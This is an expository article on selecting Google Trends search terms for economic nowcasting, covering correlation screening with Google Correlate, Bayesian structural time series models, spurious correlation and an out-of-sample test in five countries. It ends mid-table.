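# Choosing Google Trends search terms for economic forecasting: correlation screening, cross-validation, expert judgment and root-term expansion

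## What Google Trends measures and four ways to choose search terms

Google Trends is a free public service that shows how popular a search has been on Google in a given place over time, with data from January 2004 onward. Economists use it because search data come out within days, whereas statistical offices publish the unemployment rate, inflation and gross domestic product (GDP) weeks or months after the period they cover, and often revise the figures later. Someone who has just lost a job may look up unemployment benefits the same evening, and someone thinking of buying a new car often compares models online well before a dealer reports the sale.

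Google Trends returns a series for almost any word or phrase that enough people search for, but most of these series have nothing to do with the economy, so a forecaster has to choose among them. The target, meaning the economic series the forecaster wants to predict, has a few hundred monthly values at best. With so little data, the choice of search terms can determine whether the forecast is accurate, and researchers have made that choice in quite different ways.

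### How Google builds the index

Google Trends does not report numbers of searches. Du and Hsieh (2023), in *Leveraging Online Search Data as a Source of Marketing Insights*, break the calculation into three steps. Google draws a random sample of the searches from the chosen place and time range. For each week or month in that range, it works out what share of the sampled searches match the query. It then multiplies all the shares by one constant, so that the largest becomes 100. If $V_{i,t}$ is the number of sampled searches for term $i$ in period $t$, and $T_t$ the number of all sampled searches in that period, the index is

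$$S_{i,t} = 100 \times \frac{V_{i,t}/T_t}{\max_s \left(V_{i,s}/T_s\right)}$$

Suppose a sample holds 1,000,000 searches in one month, 200 of them for "unemployment benefits", and 2,000,000 the next month, 300 of them for that term. The term's share falls from 0.020 to 0.015 per cent, so Google Trends gives the first month a value of 100 and the second a value of 75, even though the number of searches for the term rose by half.

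A falling index can therefore mean that fewer people are searching for something, or only that people now use Google more for other things. Over long samples the second effect is large. Woloszko (2020) notes in the OECD working paper *Tracking Activity in Real Time with Google Trends* that most series drift downwards because Google's user base has grown so much since 2004. The US series for "science", for example, declined as the general public joined an early population of expert users. Every series is divided by the same total $T_t$, so the drift is common to all of them. Two unrelated searches can decline together for this reason alone, and an economic series that happened to fall over the same years would correlate with both. Woloszko first estimates this shared trend and subtracts it from each series.

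Rescaling to 100 does less harm, because multiplying a series by a constant leaves its correlation with the target unchanged. But it makes separate downloads awkward to combine, because a new record month lowers every earlier value and Google rounds to whole numbers. Moon and Barlev (2026), in a tutorial for psychologists, point out that a single extreme spike can squeeze all the other variation into values below 1. They also warn that zeros mark volumes under Google's undisclosed privacy threshold and should be treated as missing data. Google adds random noise to protect privacy and draws new samples, so the same query can return different numbers on different days. Google also changed how it locates searches in January 2011 and how it collects the data in January 2016. Because of these breaks, Woloszko leaves 2011 and 2016 out of the evaluation.

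Google (2025) has begun testing an API that scales data consistently across requests. The data go back only 1,800 days, or about 60 months, which makes them of little help for macroeconomic work. For example, a window ending in December 2026 misses both the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic slump.

### Terms, topics and categories

A search term is a literal query. Google's *Compare Trends search terms* explains that the term *banana* also counts searches for "banana sandwich", and that a two-word term counts any search containing both words, in any order. A term does not count misspellings, synonyms or plurals. Users can join terms with a plus sign or exclude words with a minus sign, so they can construct a practically unlimited number of series.

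Literal matching brings in searches that use the term with another meaning. For example, Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022) note in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data* that "jobs" may pick up searches for Steve Jobs. Searches about his death in October 2011 would then look like searches by people looking for work.

A topic is a group of queries that Google treats as having the same meaning, in any language. The topic "Recession" includes "recession", "downturn" and "economic depression". According to Woloszko, Google forms these groups partly from the links that people click after a search, which is how it can tell "apple" the company from "apple" the fruit. There is no fixed list of topics, so researchers find them by trying words on the website.

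Google sorts searches into about 1,200 predefined subject categories, arranged in a five-level hierarchy. "Welfare & Unemployment", for example, covers searches about unemployment, food stamps and the social security office. Google assigns searches to categories probabilistically, so a search for "apple" may count partly towards computers, partly towards food and partly towards entertainment (Choi and Varian, 2011, *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*). A researcher can download the series for a whole category or use the category to narrow a term. Google's *Refine Trends results by category* gives the example of "jaguar", where a category separates searches for the animal from searches for the car.

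Topics and categories reduce the ambiguity but give researchers somewhat less control. Google does not disclose which queries they contain, and errors in the grouping can matter for economics. Woloszko found that in Canada the topic "unemployment benefits" consists mostly of French queries, so it tracks Québec's labour market more than the country's.

### More candidates than observations

For time ranges of roughly five years or more, the website returns monthly data. A forecaster who wants the full history has 275 observations from January 2004 to November 2026, and only 91 complete quarters for a quarterly target such as GDP. The possible predictors include 1,200 categories, an unknown number of topics and a practically unlimited supply of terms, which is too many for ordinary regression. With as many predictors as observations, it can usually fit the past exactly, even if every predictor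 is noise, and with more predictors than observations it has no unique solution. Woloszko had 248 search series but only 61 quarters of GDP for a single country, and pooled 46 countries to get 2,806 observations, which isn't an option for someone interested only in one country's unemployment rate.

Testing the candidates one at a time does not solve the problem either. If a researcher tests 1,200 series that have no relation to the target, and accepts a five per cent risk of error on each, about 60 will pass by chance. That figure assumes series without trends or seasonal patterns, both of which are common in search data. A false predictor is a series that correlates with the target in the sample, by chance or through a shared trend or seasonal pattern, but does not help to forecast it afterwards.

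### How forecasters judge a search series

Most of this literature is about nowcasts, which are estimates of the current or just-ended period made before the official figure comes out. Choi and Varian call this "predicting the present". In their example, searches about cars in the second week of June help estimate June's car sales, which the statistical office reports in July.

A search series is worth having only if it improves on what a forecaster could do without it. The model without search data is the benchmark. For US sales of motor vehicles and parts, Choi and Varian used a benchmark that predicts each month from the month before and the same month a year earlier:

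$$y_t = b_0 + b_1 y_{t-1} + b_{12} y_{t-12} + e_t$$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of sales and $e_t$ the error. This model accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in sales. When they added two of Google's categories, "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance", the figure rose to 82 per cent. That is in-sample fit: the researcher measures how well the equation matches the same data that determined its coefficients. It can only rise when predictors join the equation, useful or not.

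An out-of-sample test is harder to pass. The forecaster estimates the model on data up to one month, predicts the next, compares the prediction with the outcome, then moves forward a month and repeats. Adding search data lowered the average absolute error for car sales from 6.34 to 5.66 per cent in such a test. The result can also depend on the years tested. In Choi and Varian's second example, weekly first claims for US unemployment benefits, two search categories about jobs and welfare were marginally significant in the sample, but they raised the average error from 3.37 to 3.68 per cent over the whole test period. During the recession of December 2007 to June 2009, they lowered it from 3.98 to 3.44 per cent.

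Later studies mostly report the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared forecast error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(y_t - \hat{y}_t\right)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast and $n$ the number of forecasts. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Some authors report the mean squared forecast error (MSFE), which is the same quantity before taking the root. The two are easy to confuse when comparing studies, and an RMSE 10 per cent below the benchmark's is equivalent to an MSFE 19 per cent below it. The choice of benchmark matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Woloszko's model had an RMSE 17 per cent lower, on average across countries, than a model using only past GDP growth, but it did not on average beat models built on standard economic indicators once those indicators had been published.

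Shrinkage methods, which also recur throughout, pull the coefficients of weak predictors towards zero. This makes estimation possible even with more predictors than observations. Ridge regression makes coefficients smaller but keeps every predictor, while the lasso sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Spike-and-slab regression gives each predictor a probability of belonging in the equation. Choi and Varian applied spike-and-slab regression to Australian consumer confidence, where it was not obvious which categories to use. The method favoured "Crime & Justice" and two categories about vehicles. Choi and Varian could explain the vehicle categories through the price of petrol, but they could not explain "Crime & Justice" and said there was no way to know whether that correlation would persist.

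### Four ways to choose

Kohns and Bhattacharjee, who used judgement to choose search series for nowcasting US GDP, write that there is "no consensus on how to optimally select search terms". They group earlier methods into four classes.

- **Correlation screening** keeps the search series that correlate most strongly with the target in past data. Researchers mostly did this with Google Correlate, a tool that searched Google's records for the closest matches to a series that the user supplied. Its data stop in 2017.
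- **Cross-validation** chooses by errors on held-out observations. The researcher sets aside part of the past data, estimates the model on the rest, measures the errors on the part set aside, and repeats this with other parts. The selection or setting with the smallest average error wins.
- **Expert choice** starts from the economics. The researcher asks what a person affected by a layoff or a rise in mortgage rates would type, and uses those queries. Kohns and Bhattacharjee call this "backward induction", since the reasoning runs from the event back to the search.
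- **Root-term expansion** begins in the same way, with a few root terms that the researcher picks, and then adds the related searches that Google lists for each. The list grows in directions the researcher may not have thought of, though still within reach of the starting words.

Correlation screening and cross-validation both use data to select search terms. Correlation screening picks series that moved with the target in the data used to find them, whereas cross-validation checks whether a series improves predictions for observations not used in the estimation. Cross-validation therefore offers more protection against false predictors, but less so when the same held-out data are used repeatedly, because the best of many variants may have performed well by luck. Woloszko deliberately avoided an automated search over model settings for this reason.

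Expert choice and root terms rely on meaning, so they are less likely to admit a series with no conceivable link to the target. They can miss useful searches that nobody would guess, and two experts will not write the same list. Google recently added a feature similar to root-term expansion, which it labels experimental. Kalush (2026) announced in *An easier way to explore Search trends with Gemini* that users of the Trends website can now describe an area of interest and receive up to eight search terms from Google's Gemini model.

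### The candidate pool and the model

The four classes overlap a good deal in practice. Kohns and Bhattacharjee picked 37 topics and categories by judgement, then relied on shrinkage to remove any with little predictive power. They list Choi and Varian's work under correlation screening through Google Correlate, but in the December 2011 version of that paper, Choi and Varian took their series from Google's categories, choosing them partly by reasoning about what unemployed people would search for and partly by spike-and-slab regression.

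In every study, researchers first choose which series enter the candidate pool, then choose which of those series enter the forecasting model and with what weight. Between these two decisions, they may also use a preselection step to discard candidates before estimating the model.

| Study and target | How the pool arose | What happened to the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Varian, US car sales | Google's automotive categories | Trial and error; two categories kept for their in-sample fit |
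| Choi and Varian, Australian consumer confidence | Google's category data for Australia | Spike-and-slab regression; three categories kept |
| Woloszko, GDP growth in 46 countries | 215 categories and 33 topics, by judgement | All entered a neural network |
| Kohns and Bhattacharjee, US GDP growth | 37 topics and categories, by judgement | Shrinkage |

If a useful search term is left out of the initial pool, no statistical method can recover it. A useless term in the pool may still be dropped later, but the more useless terms there are, the more likely some are to survive by chance. Good results from applying shrinkage to an expert's list are therefore evidence about the combination, and provide little evidence of how well the same shrinkage would work on thousands of unfiltered series.

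The distinction also matters for interpreting out-of-sample tests. In the car example, Choi and Varian correctly re-estimated the coefficients each month using only earlier data. But they had picked "Trucks & SUVs" and "Automotive Insurance" because these improved the fit over the whole period from 2004 to July 2011, including the months that the test treated as unknown. Some of the measured gain may come from using those months to choose the categories. Expert lists can have a milder form of the same problem. Kohns and Bhattacharjee's pool includes the topic "foreclosure", which was very popular during the financial crisis but much less so in the pandemic recession. An economist drawing up a list in 2006 might well have left it out.

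## Correlation screening with Google Correlate and why it finds false predictors

Most correlation screening has used Google Correlate, which Google launched in May 2011. The tool worked like Google Trends in reverse. A user uploaded a series, such as monthly car sales, and received a list of the searches whose popularity had correlated most closely with it. In *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (2011), Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues presented it as a way to choose queries without knowing beforehand which ones should matter.

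The tool ranked queries by the ordinary correlation coefficient. For a search series $x$ and a target $y$ over $T$ periods, this is

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar{x})^2 \sum_t (y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

The correlation coefficient equals 1 when the two series move in exact proportion, −1 when they move in exact opposition, and is near 0 when knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. *Nearest Neighbor Search in Google Correlate* (Vanderkam and Schonberger, 2013) describes the approximate search method that let the tool search millions of query series in under 200 milliseconds. Users received up to 100 queries, and Google hid any with a correlation below 0.6. Users could also enter a search term instead of a series, such as Google's (2011) example of "ribosome", which people look up less in summer.

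Matt Mohebbi, one of the engineers who built Google Correlate, wrote in *Google Correlate expands to 49 additional countries* (2012) that he hoped researchers would use it to generate new hypotheses. Forecasters often put the matches straight into a model without forming a hypothesis first. Because Correlate's data lagged, they used it to find queries and then downloaded up-to-date series for those queries from Google Trends, as in the French flu study *Real Time Influenza Monitoring Using Hospital Big Data*. Correlate's data stopped in 2017. Google closed the tool on 15 December 2019, according to The Hans India's *20 Google Products and Services That Shut Down in 2019* (2019), which took the date from Correlate's own page.

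Correlate grew out of Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from searches. To build it, Google's engineers compared 50 million common queries with official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and kept 45. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best matches, because the American basketball season runs through the winter. The estimates followed the official figures closely at first, but they missed the start of the 2009 pandemic, and at one point in the 2012–13 season they were about twice the official count. The choice of queries was probably only part of the reason, since news about flu also led healthy people to search for it and Google kept changing its search engine. Google stopped publishing current estimates in August 2015.

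### Scott and Varian's model

Steven Scott, a statistician at Google, and Hal Varian, the company's chief economist, developed the Bayesian structural time series (BSTS) model, which could take all 100 of Correlate's queries and discard most of them. It combines a model of the target's own past with spike-and-slab regression on the search data. In *Bayesian Variable Selection for Nowcasting Economic Time Series* (2015), they present it as a way to handle what they call a "fat regression", a problem with more predictors than observations.

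The tutorial *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) explains the division of labour with weekly first claims for US unemployment benefits. Past claims have a visible trend and a strong yearly pattern. Searches such as "how to file for unemployment" add information about the current week. The model has one part for each:

$$y_t = \mu_t + \tau_t + \beta' x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

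$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \delta_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad \delta_t = \delta_{t-1} + v_t$$

$$\tau_t = -\sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\tau_{t-s} + w_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the level of the target and $\delta_t$ is its slope. Both receive random shocks each period, so the trend can bend. The seasonal effects $\tau_t$ sum to zero over a full year of $S$ periods, apart from another random shock that lets the pattern change slowly. The vector $x_t$ holds the search series for the same period, and $\beta$ holds their coefficients. A search series that shares only a smooth trend or a steady seasonal pattern with the target adds little, because the trend and seasonal terms already account for those movements.

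The spike-and-slab prior handles the choice among search series. Each candidate $j$ has a switch $\gamma_j$, which is 1 if the series is in the equation and 0 if its coefficient is exactly zero. Before looking at the data, the researcher states how many predictors seem likely to belong. If the answer is $k$ out of $K$, each switch is on with probability $\pi = k/K$:

$$p(\gamma) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \pi^{\gamma_j}(1-\pi)^{1-\gamma_j}$$

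This is the spike, a lump of probability at zero. The slab is a normal distribution for the coefficients of the series that are switched on, centred on zero and wide enough for the data to decide their size:

$$\beta_\gamma \mid \gamma, \sigma^2 \sim N\!\left(0,\; \sigma^2\left(\Omega_\gamma^{-1}\right)^{-1}\right), \qquad \Omega^{-1} = \frac{\kappa}{n}\left[w\,X'X + (1-w)\,\mathrm{diag}(X'X)\right]$$

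Here $X$ is the matrix of search data, $n$ is the number of observations and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance. The number $\kappa$ sets the prior's weight, so $\kappa = 1$ gives the prior as much influence as a single observation. The weight $w$ mixes $X'X$ with its diagonal because $X'X$ has no inverse when there are more predictors than observations.

A computer then draws thousands of versions of the model in proportion to their plausibility. In each round it first draws a trend and a seasonal pattern, given the current coefficients, and subtracts them from the target. It then goes through the candidates one at a time, switching each on or off at random. A series is more likely to be switched on if it reduces the error left by the others, but every extra predictor carries a penalty. Finally, the computer draws new coefficients and variances and starts the next round. A series' inclusion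 probability is the share of rounds in which it is on. The forecast averages all the rounds, so it does not depend on a single best selection.

### What the model selected

Scott and Varian applied the model to several US series. The results for claims and retail sales come from the slides of a 2013 talk, *Predicting the Present with Bayesian Structural Time Series*, and the other two come from the 2015 chapter.

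| Target | Candidates | Leading predictors (inclusion probability where given) | Matches with no obvious link |
|---|---|---|---|
| First claims for unemployment benefits | 100 Correlate queries | "unemployment office" (1), "filing for unemployment" (0.94), "idaho unemployment" (0.47) | "sirius internet radio" (0.14), "sirius internet" (0.11) |
| Retail sales | 100 Correlate queries and over 100 economic categories | "Home Financing" (0.98), "Welfare & Unemployment" (0.80) | "msn horoscope" |
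| Consumer sentiment | 151 economic categories | "Financial Planning" (in almost every round), "Investing" | "Search Engines" |
| Background checks on gun buyers | 100 Correlate queries | "gun stores" | "bread", "baking" |

The gun example most clearly shows what the model adds to plain screening. Scott and Varian uploaded the monthly number of background checks, and "bread" came second on Correlate's list. They explain that the hunting season in many states starts around Thanksgiving, when Americans also bake. "Gun stores" ranked only 36th, but it was by far the best predictor once the model included a seasonal component. Adding it to trend and season cut the average absolute error from 0.34 to 0.15. Scott and Varian also tried all 585 Google categories in place of the Correlate queries, with 107 months of data. "Hunting & Shooting" had an inclusion probability of 0.97, and the next category,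 "Adventure Travel", had 0.09.

Inclusion probabilities can mislead when candidates are close substitutes. The retail pool had 24 categories about cars and other vehicles, and none stood out individually, but 61 per cent of the rounds included at least one. Searches about vehicles were evidently useful to the model, but the category selected varied from round to round.

For consumer sentiment, the average error fell by about 14 per cent, from 5.2 per cent with a model using only the previous month's value to 4.5 per cent. For unemployment claims, Scott and Varian found that search data improved the forecasts little in normal times but helped the model adapt quickly when the recession began. Choi and Varian had found a similar result for unemployment claims using two categories.

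All of these gains are weaker evidence than they look. The 0.15 for gun checks is an in-sample error. The consumer sentiment figures come from one-step-ahead predictions, which use sentiment data only up to the previous month, but Scott and Varian estimated the coefficients from the whole sample, including the months they were predicting. If the user uploads the full series to Correlate, the later months also influence the choice of queries, as in Choi and Varian's car test.

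Scott and Varian acknowledged some odd selections. They had "no explanation" for the "Search Engines" category, although they noticed it changed direction around the start of the recession. When they used the full set of predictors for retail sales, the most important was "Scientific Equipment". In a related paper, they warned that Correlate's strongest predictors are often "spurious regressors" without a "plausible economic justification". In *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?*, Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues (2019) repeat this warning before testing the method out of sample in five countries.

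The inclusion probabilities are also suspect, because Correlate had already used the same data to pick the 100 candidate queries from millions. For unemployment claims, Scott and Varian expected three predictors out of those 100, so each query started with a probability of 3 per cent. If the prior had allowed for a million candidates, each would have started at three in a million. By a rough calculation, the data raised the odds for "filing for unemployment" about 500-fold, which takes 3 per cent to 94 per cent but three in a million only to about 0.15 per cent. We can still be confident that people who search for that phrase have something to do with unemployment claims because of what the words mean, but "sirius internet radio" has no such support.

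### How high a correlation chance can produce

The size of the problem follows from a short calculation. Take one search series that has nothing to do with the target, and suppose for now that neither series has any memory, so each month's value is independent of the last. If both are normally distributed, the squared correlation follows a known distribution, $r^2 \sim \mathrm{Beta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{T-2}{2}\right)$, as *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) sets out. A standard approximation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher is easier to work with:

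$$\tanh^{-1}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \;\approx\; N\!\left(0,\; \frac{1}{T-3}\right)$$

With 104 monthly observations, about as many as Scott and Varian had, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.10. A single unrelated series then has a 5 per cent chance of a correlation beyond ±0.19.

Now take $N$ unrelated candidates and keep the best. A level that each candidate exceeds with probability $1/N$ is one that, on average, a single candidate out of $N$ will exceed. Let $z$ be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in absolute size with probability $1/N$. Then the best correlation is about

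$$r_{\max} \approx \tanh\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{T-3}}\right)$$

For $N = 1{,}000$, $z$ is 3.29, and with $T = 104$ the formula gives $\tanh(0.327) = 0.32$. For a million candidates, $z$ is 4.89 and the result is 0.45. The best match exceeds these levels in about 63 per cent of samples, so they are typical values, not upper limits. The table repeats the calculation for shorter and longer histories.

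| Unrelated candidates | 60 months | 104 months | 275 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

*Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* (2023) reports a simulation of a million pairs of unrelated normal variables with 50 observations each. The highest correlation among them was 0.64, compared with the 0.61 given by the formula.

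The highest correlation that arises by chance grows slowly with the number of candidates. Multiplying the pool by a thousand raises it only from 0.32 to 0.45, although in principle it can get arbitrarily close to 1 if the pool keeps growing while the sample stays fixed. Real queries overlap substantially, as "unemployment office" and "unemployment offices" do, so a pool of millions behaves like a smaller pool of independent queries.

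Using several screened series together makes the fit look much better. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) illustrates this with combinations of four unrelated variables, and *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) studies how high the correlation of such combinations can go. Suppose five unrelated series each have a correlation of 0.42 with the target, which is realistic for the top of a list drawn from a million. Because each partly resembles the target in this sample, they also correlate with one another, at about $0.42^2 = 0.18$. A regression on all five then has an $R^2$ of

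$$\frac{5 \times 0.18}{1 + 4 \times 0.18} = 0.52$$

Five meaningless series would thus account for half of the target's variation in the past, and for none of it in the future.

Economic series are rarely independent from month to month. If they were, Google's cutoff of 0.6 would look safe on these figures. With 104 observations, even the best of a million unrelated queries would usually fall well short of the cutoff, and Correlate would return an empty list.

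### Persistent series

Unemployment and many search series change little from month to month. Two such series can drift in the same direction for years, each for its own reasons. A correlation based on 104 months of data then reflects only a few separate movements.

A standard result for two unrelated stationary series (ones that keep returning to a fixed average) says how much information is lost. If $\rho_x(k)$ and $\rho_y(k)$ are the autocorrelations, meaning the correlations of each series with its own value $k$ months earlier, then

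$$\mathrm{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{T}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k)\right]$$

In the simplest case, each month's value equals a fraction $\phi$ of last month's plus a new shock. The autocorrelation at $k$ months is then $\phi^k$. The sum becomes a geometric series, and the variance is the same as it would be for independent data with a sample of

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T\,\frac{1-\phi_x\phi_y}{1+\phi_x\phi_y}$$

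If both series have an autocorrelation of 0.5, the 104 months provide as much information about their correlation as 62 independent months would. If both have 0.9, which is common for macroeconomic data, the equivalent number is $104 \times 0.19/1.81$, or about 11. With 11 independent observations, a single unrelated series shows a correlation of ±0.6 or stronger about 5 per cent of the time.

Out of every 1,000 persistent but irrelevant queries, about 50 would pass Google's cutoff. Out of a million, about 50,000 would pass, and Correlate would show the user only the top 100, all with correlations of roughly 0.9. The approximation is crude this far out in the tails, but it agrees with what happened when people gave the tool meaningless data.

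For *Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data*, two researchers uploaded about 500 random series of each of several kinds to Correlate, shortly before Google closed it, and recorded the matches. Some of the series were weekly random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Correlate found at least one query with a correlation above 0.6 for 99 per cent of these walks. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.87, and for one walk in twenty the best match was about 0.97 or higher. By contrast, when the researchers assigned each US state a random value from a normal distribution, fewer than a third of the resulting patterns had any match above 0.6.

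*Assessing Spurious Correlations in Big Search Data* lists the 90 queries that most closely matched one random walk. They include a run of queries about pregnancy, and even the lowest correlation on the list is above 0.93. A forecaster who had uploaded a real economic series and got this list might well have explained the matches by a link between births and household spending. Related queries move together, so when one matches by chance, the others tend to match too. A coherent theme on the list is therefore weak evidence of a real link.

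A shared seasonal pattern has a similar effect. If two monthly series consist mostly of the same yearly cycle, 104 months contain little more than 12 distinct values, and any two series that peak in November will match. This is how "bread" got onto the gun list. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* describes the general mechanism, in which a useless predictor can correlate strongly with the target because it is related to a useful one. Unlike a chance match, such a correlation may persist for years, but the series adds nothing once the model accounts for the season.

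### What differencing and seasonal adjustment leave

The usual remedy for slow drift is differencing, which replaces each value with its change from the previous month. For two series with an autocorrelation of 0.9, the monthly changes have an autocorrelation of about −0.05. The 103 changes are equivalent to about 100 independent observations, compared with 11 without differencing, and a single unrelated series has practically no chance of reaching a correlation of ±0.6. Seasonal adjustment removes the typical effect of each calendar month, which addresses false matches such as "bread" and "high school basketball".

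Subtracting a straight-line trend is a weaker treatment. Scott and Varian did this to the consumer sentiment predictors after seasonally adjusting them, and judged from plots that it was enough. Subtracting the line removes steady growth or decline, but a series that drifts up for three years and then down for four will still show that pattern afterward.

Differencing and seasonal adjustment don't change the number of candidates. Even when both are done perfectly, the best match among a million unrelated series still has a correlation of about 0.45 with a target of about 104 months. Google's cutoff would hide that match, but a researcher screening series from Google Trends doesn't have the cutoff, and a correlation of 0.45 would look impressive for monthly changes.

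One-off events can also produce false predictors. Suppose two unrelated series both jump by eight standard deviations in the same month, as many did in the financial crisis or at the start of the pandemic. Over 104 months, that single month produces a correlation of about 0.38. Scott and Varian noticed that such jumps can also be useful, since their two best predictors of retail sales were not especially highly correlated with it but had "shocks" in the right places. With only one recession in the sample, correlation can't distinguish a query that responds to recessions from one that happened to spike in the same autumn.

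Differencing can also weaken real predictors. Because Google samples searches, each value of the index contains some random error. Suppose the true values of a search series have an autocorrelation of 0.9, and random error makes up 9 per cent of the measured variance. Taking monthly changes removes most of the slow movement but doubles the variance of the error, so that error makes up half of the total variance. If the true correlation with the target were 0.8 both before and after differencing, the measured correlation would fall from 0.76 to 0.57, which is below Google's cutoff.

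The order of the steps also matters. Correlate compared the user's series with search series that still had their trends and seasonal patterns, so those patterns partly determined which 100 queries it returned. Differencing the results afterwards could remove false predictors, but it could not recover a good query that had ranked 101st. "Gun stores" ranked 36th, behind "bread" and "baking", and so made the list easily, but a useful query for a target with a stronger trend might have been left out.

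### Screening without Google Correlate

Since 2019, researchers have had no public tool that searches all of Google's queries for those that correlate with a given series. They can still screen terms by correlation, but they must first list the terms and download each series from Google Trends. This protects against false predictors, mostly because the pool is much smaller. With 20 unrelated candidates and 104 independent observations, the highest correlation arising by chance is about 0.19.

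The simplest version ranks such a list by correlation. The health study *Dengue nowcasting in Brazil by combining official surveillance data and Google Trends* took keywords about dengue fever from earlier research and compared them with monthly case numbers from 2013 to 2023. "Sintomas dengue" (dengue symptoms) had a correlation of 0.93 and "dengue" 0.90. Every keyword already concerned the disease, so the ranking served only to identify the phrases people used most consistently. The top two terms had a correlation of 0.97 with each other, so it would have been hard to separate their effects in a regression.

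Besher, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, use a more elaborate screen. Their main target is a monthly US index of uncertainty about climate policy, which its creators compiled from articles in eight newspapers. The candidates are 137 macroeconomic and financial series, plus Google searches such as "climate policy", "carbon credits" and "clean energy". Four tests decide which of them go forward:

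- **Cross-correlation** compares the two series at various leads and lags, so it can detect searches that rise before the index does.
- **Granger causality** asks whether past values of the candidate improve a linear prediction of the index beyond what the index's own past provides. Besher and colleagues run this test on differenced data.
- **Transfer entropy** asks a similar question without assuming that the relationship is linear.
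- **Wavelet coherence** looks for periods and cycle lengths at which the two series move together, even if they do not do so over the whole sample.

Besher and colleagues normally keep an economic series only if at least two tests support it. Where several series carry much the same information, they keep the one that passes more tests. For example, they prefer hourly earnings in construction to earnings in all goods-producing industries. They make a few exceptions, such as keeping stock market growth, which passes one test, because earlier research supports it. This leaves 60 predictors. They apply the same four tests to the search terms to remove those whose spikes have nothing to do with policy, then put the remaining terms into Scott and Varian's BSTS model. They report that this model forecasts better than the competing models and that the search data add predictive power.

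Requiring a term to pass at least two of the four tests is a sensible precaution, but its strength is hard to estimate. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent error rate, an unrelated series would pass at least two of them 1.4 per cent of the time. But all four use the same data, so a coincidence that produces a false pass on one test will often do so on another. In the worst case the rate would be 10 per cent, twice that of a single test. Even at that rate, a short list of search terms about climate policy would yield only a few false predictors. A million unfiltered queries would yield about 14,000 even if the tests were independent.

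## An out-of-sample test of correlation screening in five countries

Scott and Varian estimated their coefficients from the same months they were predicting. In a 2020 study in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, Niesert and colleagues at Erasmus University Rotterdam instead tested the BSTS model on months that had not been used to estimate it. They predicted unemployment, consumer prices and consumer confidence in the US, the UK, Canada, Germany and Japan. To their knowledge, the study was the first to use Google Correlate systematically for out-of-sample nowcasts. Kohns and Bhattacharjee classify it as correlation screening, but experts chose many of its candidate series, so it can also be used to compare the two methods.

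### The design

The data cover 155 months, from February 2004 to December 2016. For each target in each country, Niesert and colleagues picked about 60 Google categories by reading Google's descriptions of them, such as "Job listings" for unemployment. They then uploaded the target to Google Correlate and took up to 50 queries with the strongest positive correlations and up to 50 with the strongest negative ones, leaving out any that stayed constant for more than a year. They could not obtain queries for consumer prices in Canada and the UK, so only 13 of the 15 combinations of target and country have them.

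They renewed the list of queries every January and gave Correlate only the target's past values. The nowcasts for 2015, for example, used queries that had correlated with the target up to December 2014. They chose the categories only once, but did so by description rather than by fit, so hindsight was less likely to influence the choice.

The first estimation window ended in August 2012. The model then nowcast the target for the next month, using that month's searches and the target's values up to the month before. Niesert and colleagues added the new month to the sample, re-estimated the model and nowcast the following month, continuing until December 2016. By their count, this gave 50 nowcasts.

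Such a nowcast would be more useful the later the official figure is published. Unemployment figures come out within about a week of the month's end in the US, but after about six weeks in the UK and eight in Germany. Niesert and colleagues list a two-week lag for the University of Michigan's index of US consumer confidence, but *Aggregating Google Trends* (2017) points out that the index typically appears within the month it covers. A nowcast that waits for the whole month's searches would therefore arrive too late, although the test still shows whether the selected series carry information.

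The benchmark is the same model with all search coefficients set to zero. For unemployment it has a trend and a seasonal pattern, and for prices and confidence it has only a level that moves over time. This is harder to beat than Scott and Varian's benchmark, which predicted each month's US consumer sentiment from the month before. Scott and Varian reported a 14 per cent gain over that simpler model, and Niesert and colleagues got a similar in-sample gain against it. Against their own benchmark, the in-sample gain in average absolute error was only 1 to 4 per cent, so most of the 14 per cent came from the weaker benchmark.

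They also tried a second way of searching through the possible combinations of predictors. Scott and Varian's one-at-a-time switching, known as stochastic search variable selection, can be slow when two candidates are close substitutes, because the model may have to pass through a poor combination before it reaches a better one. The Hamiltonian sampler gives each candidate $i$ a continuous variable $z_i$ and derives the switch from its sign:

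$$\gamma_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_i \ge 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

It then moves all the $z_i$ together, as if they were the coordinates of a ball rolling over a landscape where less probable combinations are higher, so several switches can flip in one move. The new sampler did not perform consistently better, which suggests that poor searching was not what limited the model.

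### Gains in unemployment, little elsewhere

Niesert and colleagues report changes in error in absolute units, which are hard to compare across countries. The table converts them into percentages of the benchmark's RMSE. A negative number means that adding search data reduced the error. The first number in each cell is for Scott and Varian's sampler and the second is for the Hamiltonian sampler.

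| Target | Country | Categories only | Categories and Correlate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | US | −5.1 / −4.2 | −6.7 / −6.4 |
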